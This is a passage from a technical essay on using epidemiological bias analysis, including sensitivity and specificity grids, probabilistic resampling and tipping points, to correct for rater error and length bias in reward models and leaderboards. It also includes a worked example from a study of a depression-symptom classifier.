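In quantitative bias analysis, the developer states how often raters make each kind of mistake and uses those rates to calculate how much of the preference for longer answers to remove, rather than choosing the amount directly. Others who disagree with the rates can repeat the calculation with their own.

Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of 10,000 comparisons, and that raters choose it in 90% of the pairs where it is truly better (Se = 0.9). A simple bias analysis also picks one value for specificity (Sp) and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula:

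| Assumed specificity | Share of pairs in which the longer answer is truly better | Corrected log-odds for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 60% | +0.41 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.50 | 25% | −1.10 |

If specificity is 0.85, raters wrongly reject the longer answer in 600 pairs and wrongly choose it in another 600. These errors cancel out, so the uncorrected share is correct. Specificity can't be below 0.40, because raters would then choose the longer answer in more than the observed 60% of pairs even if it were never better.

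If raters wrongly choose the longer answer in fewer than 30% of the pairs where it is worse (an accuracy above 0.70 on those pairs), length still indicates a better answer and the reward model is right to reward it. If their error rate is higher, the model should penalise length.

The developer now has to judge whether an error rate of 30% is plausible. It would be for persuasive wrong answers. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, readers with three minutes per answer accepted more than 40% of the wrong ones, even before the model had trained on human approval. Raters may do better with padding, since they can see that they are reading the same point twice. A developer could reasonably expect different error rates for factual questions and for requests to shorten an email, and should then analyse the two separately.

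A multidimensional bias analysis repeats the calculation for several combinations of error rates. The table gives the corrected share for each.

| | Sp 0.85 | Sp 0.70 | Sp 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se 0.80 | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| Se 0.90 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Se 1.00 | 53% | 43% | 33% |

If raters prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, it is truly better in less than half of all pairs whenever sensitivity exceeds specificity by more than 0.20. This can happen even when raters are quite accurate. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, they would be right in 82% of pairs, but the longer answer would be better in only 46%.

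Leaderboards could use the same approach. The ordinary ranking treats none of the length effect as bias, and the adjusted ranking treats all of it as bias. A model that leads in both, as ChatGPT-4o did on Chatbot Arena, keeps its lead whatever the true share is. When two models swap places between the rankings, their order depends on that share. On AlpacaEval, length control raised Mistral Large's win rate from 21.4% to 32.7% and Samba-CoE's from 27.0% to 31.5%. Interpolating between these figures puts Mistral Large ahead only if more than about four-fifths of the length effect is bias.

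### Drawing the error rates at random

The grid gives every combination equal weight. A probabilistic bias analysis weights each value by its plausibility and combines the results. For the 10,000 comparisons, it works as follows.

1. Draw a sensitivity and a specificity from stated distributions. Here, sensitivity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, and specificity anywhere from 0.60 to 0.85. Discard any draw that implies an impossible share.
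2. Calculate the chance that each label is true. Suppose the draw is 0.90 and 0.70. The longer answer is then truly better in 5,000 pairs, and raters chose it in 4,500 of them. Since it won 6,000 comparisons in total, each of those labels has a 75% chance of being true. The shorter answer won 4,000 comparisons, of which 500 were mistakes, so each of those labels has an 87.5% chance.
3. Reassign the labels at random. Keep each label with the probability from the previous step and reverse it otherwise.
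4. Refit the model to the new labels. In this example, the model is just the log-odds that the longer answer is better.
5. Add sampling error by drawing a value from a normal distribution around the new estimate, with the estimate's standard error as its standard deviation.
6. Repeat all of this several thousand times. Report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With these distributions, the median share of pairs in which the longer answer is truly better is about 52%, and the middle 95% of results run from about 39% to 62%. The share is below half in 40% of the repetitions. An ordinary confidence interval, which ignores rater error, runs from 59% to 61%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the error rates, so collecting more labels from the same raters would hardly narrow the 39% to 62% range.

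Correcting a full reward model takes more care in step 2, because the chance that a label is true should depend on the pair. If the developer reversed a quarter of the longer answers' wins at random, many of the reversals would be in pairs where the longer answer was plainly better, and the reward model would learn less about every other aspect of quality. For a win by the longer answer, the chance that the label is true is the positive predictive value, with the overall share p replaced by π, the probability that the longer answer is better given everything else the reward model can detect.

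With the same draw of the error rates, a win for the longer answer has a 96% chance of being right when π is 0.9, but 43% when π is 0.2. The developer should not take π from the uncorrected reward model, which overrates long answers if the raters do. Instead, the developer can estimate π for each draw using the corrected loss from the drug trial discussion.

### Objections to bias analysis

Critics say the inputs are arbitrary and an analyst can choose them to get any answer. Epidemiologists reply that an uncorrected analysis also has inputs. It relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that raters make no mistakes or that their mistakes cancel out. Stating assumptions at least lets others challenge them, and data can rule some of them out. The data here rule out a specificity below 0.40.

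This reply is a convincing argument for showing the assumptions, but it does not make any particular correction trustworthy. Johnson and colleagues found that correcting with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. A developer with no evidence about raters' mistakes should report the tipping point and leave the reward model uncorrected.

Another objection is that the probabilistic form gives a false impression of precision. Its range looks like a confidence interval, but its width depends on distributions that the analyst chose. If the developer in the example decided that specificity could not be below 0.70, the proportion of repetitions in which the longer answer is usually worse would fall from 40% to 8%, with no new data. Drawing the two rates independently also makes the range too narrow, because raters who are strongly drawn to long answers will have high sensitivity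 and low specificity. Epidemiologists answer that the range summarizes the stated assumptions, and that analysts should publish it with the distributions and with results for reasonable alternatives. They add that an ordinary confidence interval is also misleading, since it ignores rater error.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for reward models than for medical studies. Refitting a logistic regression 10,000 times takes minutes, but nobody will train 10,000 large reward models. A developer can first run the analysis on a small regression, with length as one of a few features, to find the tipping points. They could then freeze the reward model's internal layers and refit only the final one for each draw. BiasReducer's results suggest that changing this layer is enough to alter a preference for length considerably. Full retraining is only necessary for a few settings, such as the tipping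 point and the two ends of the plausible range. The developer should also train a policy at each of these settings, because a correction that looks right on old answers can still push the policy towards overconfidence.

Sometimes buying a small set of reference labels is the better option. If the longer answer is truly better in 40% of pairs, having experts judge about 200 random pairs gives an 80% chance of showing that the share is below half. This requires no assumption about raters' error rates, but it does assume that length does not sway the experts.

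### A published tipping-point analysis

No one appears to have published a full bias analysis of a reward model, with retraining under a range of assumed error rates. In a smaller example from text classification, an AI system's labels take the place of the raters' choices.

In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026) used language models to find tweets about nine symptoms of depression. They compared 466 users who said they had ADHD with 116 who said they were diagnosed with autism. Language about suicidal thoughts was more common among the autistic users, and language about cognitive problems was more common among those with ADHD.

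The classifier might have overestimated a symptom in one group more than in the other. To test how large this error would have to be to explain the results, the researchers reduced the higher-scoring group's scores for each symptom by 1%, then 2%, and so on up to 50%, and refitted their regression each time. The difference between the groups disappeared after a reduction of 14% to 18% for suicidal thoughts and 14% to 15% for cognitive problems. Smaller errors could explain the differences in fatigue (8% to 9%), appetite (6% to 7%) and sleep (4%).

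Whether 14% is a comfortable margin depends on how much the classifier's errors differed between the groups. Rizwan and colleagues had some evidence on this from two samples of 500 tweets labelled by another AI model. In the first sample, among tweets that their system flagged for any symptom, 47% of those from users with ADHD contained one, compared with 29% of those from autistic users. In the second, the figures were 42% and 33%. These percentages cover all symptoms, not just suicidal thoughts, so we cannot compare them directly with the tipping point. But a gap of this size could inflate the autistic users' scores, which makes the finding about suicidal thoughts less secure than its tipping point suggests. The finding about cognitive problems is safer in this respect, because the group with the higher scores had fewer false alarms.
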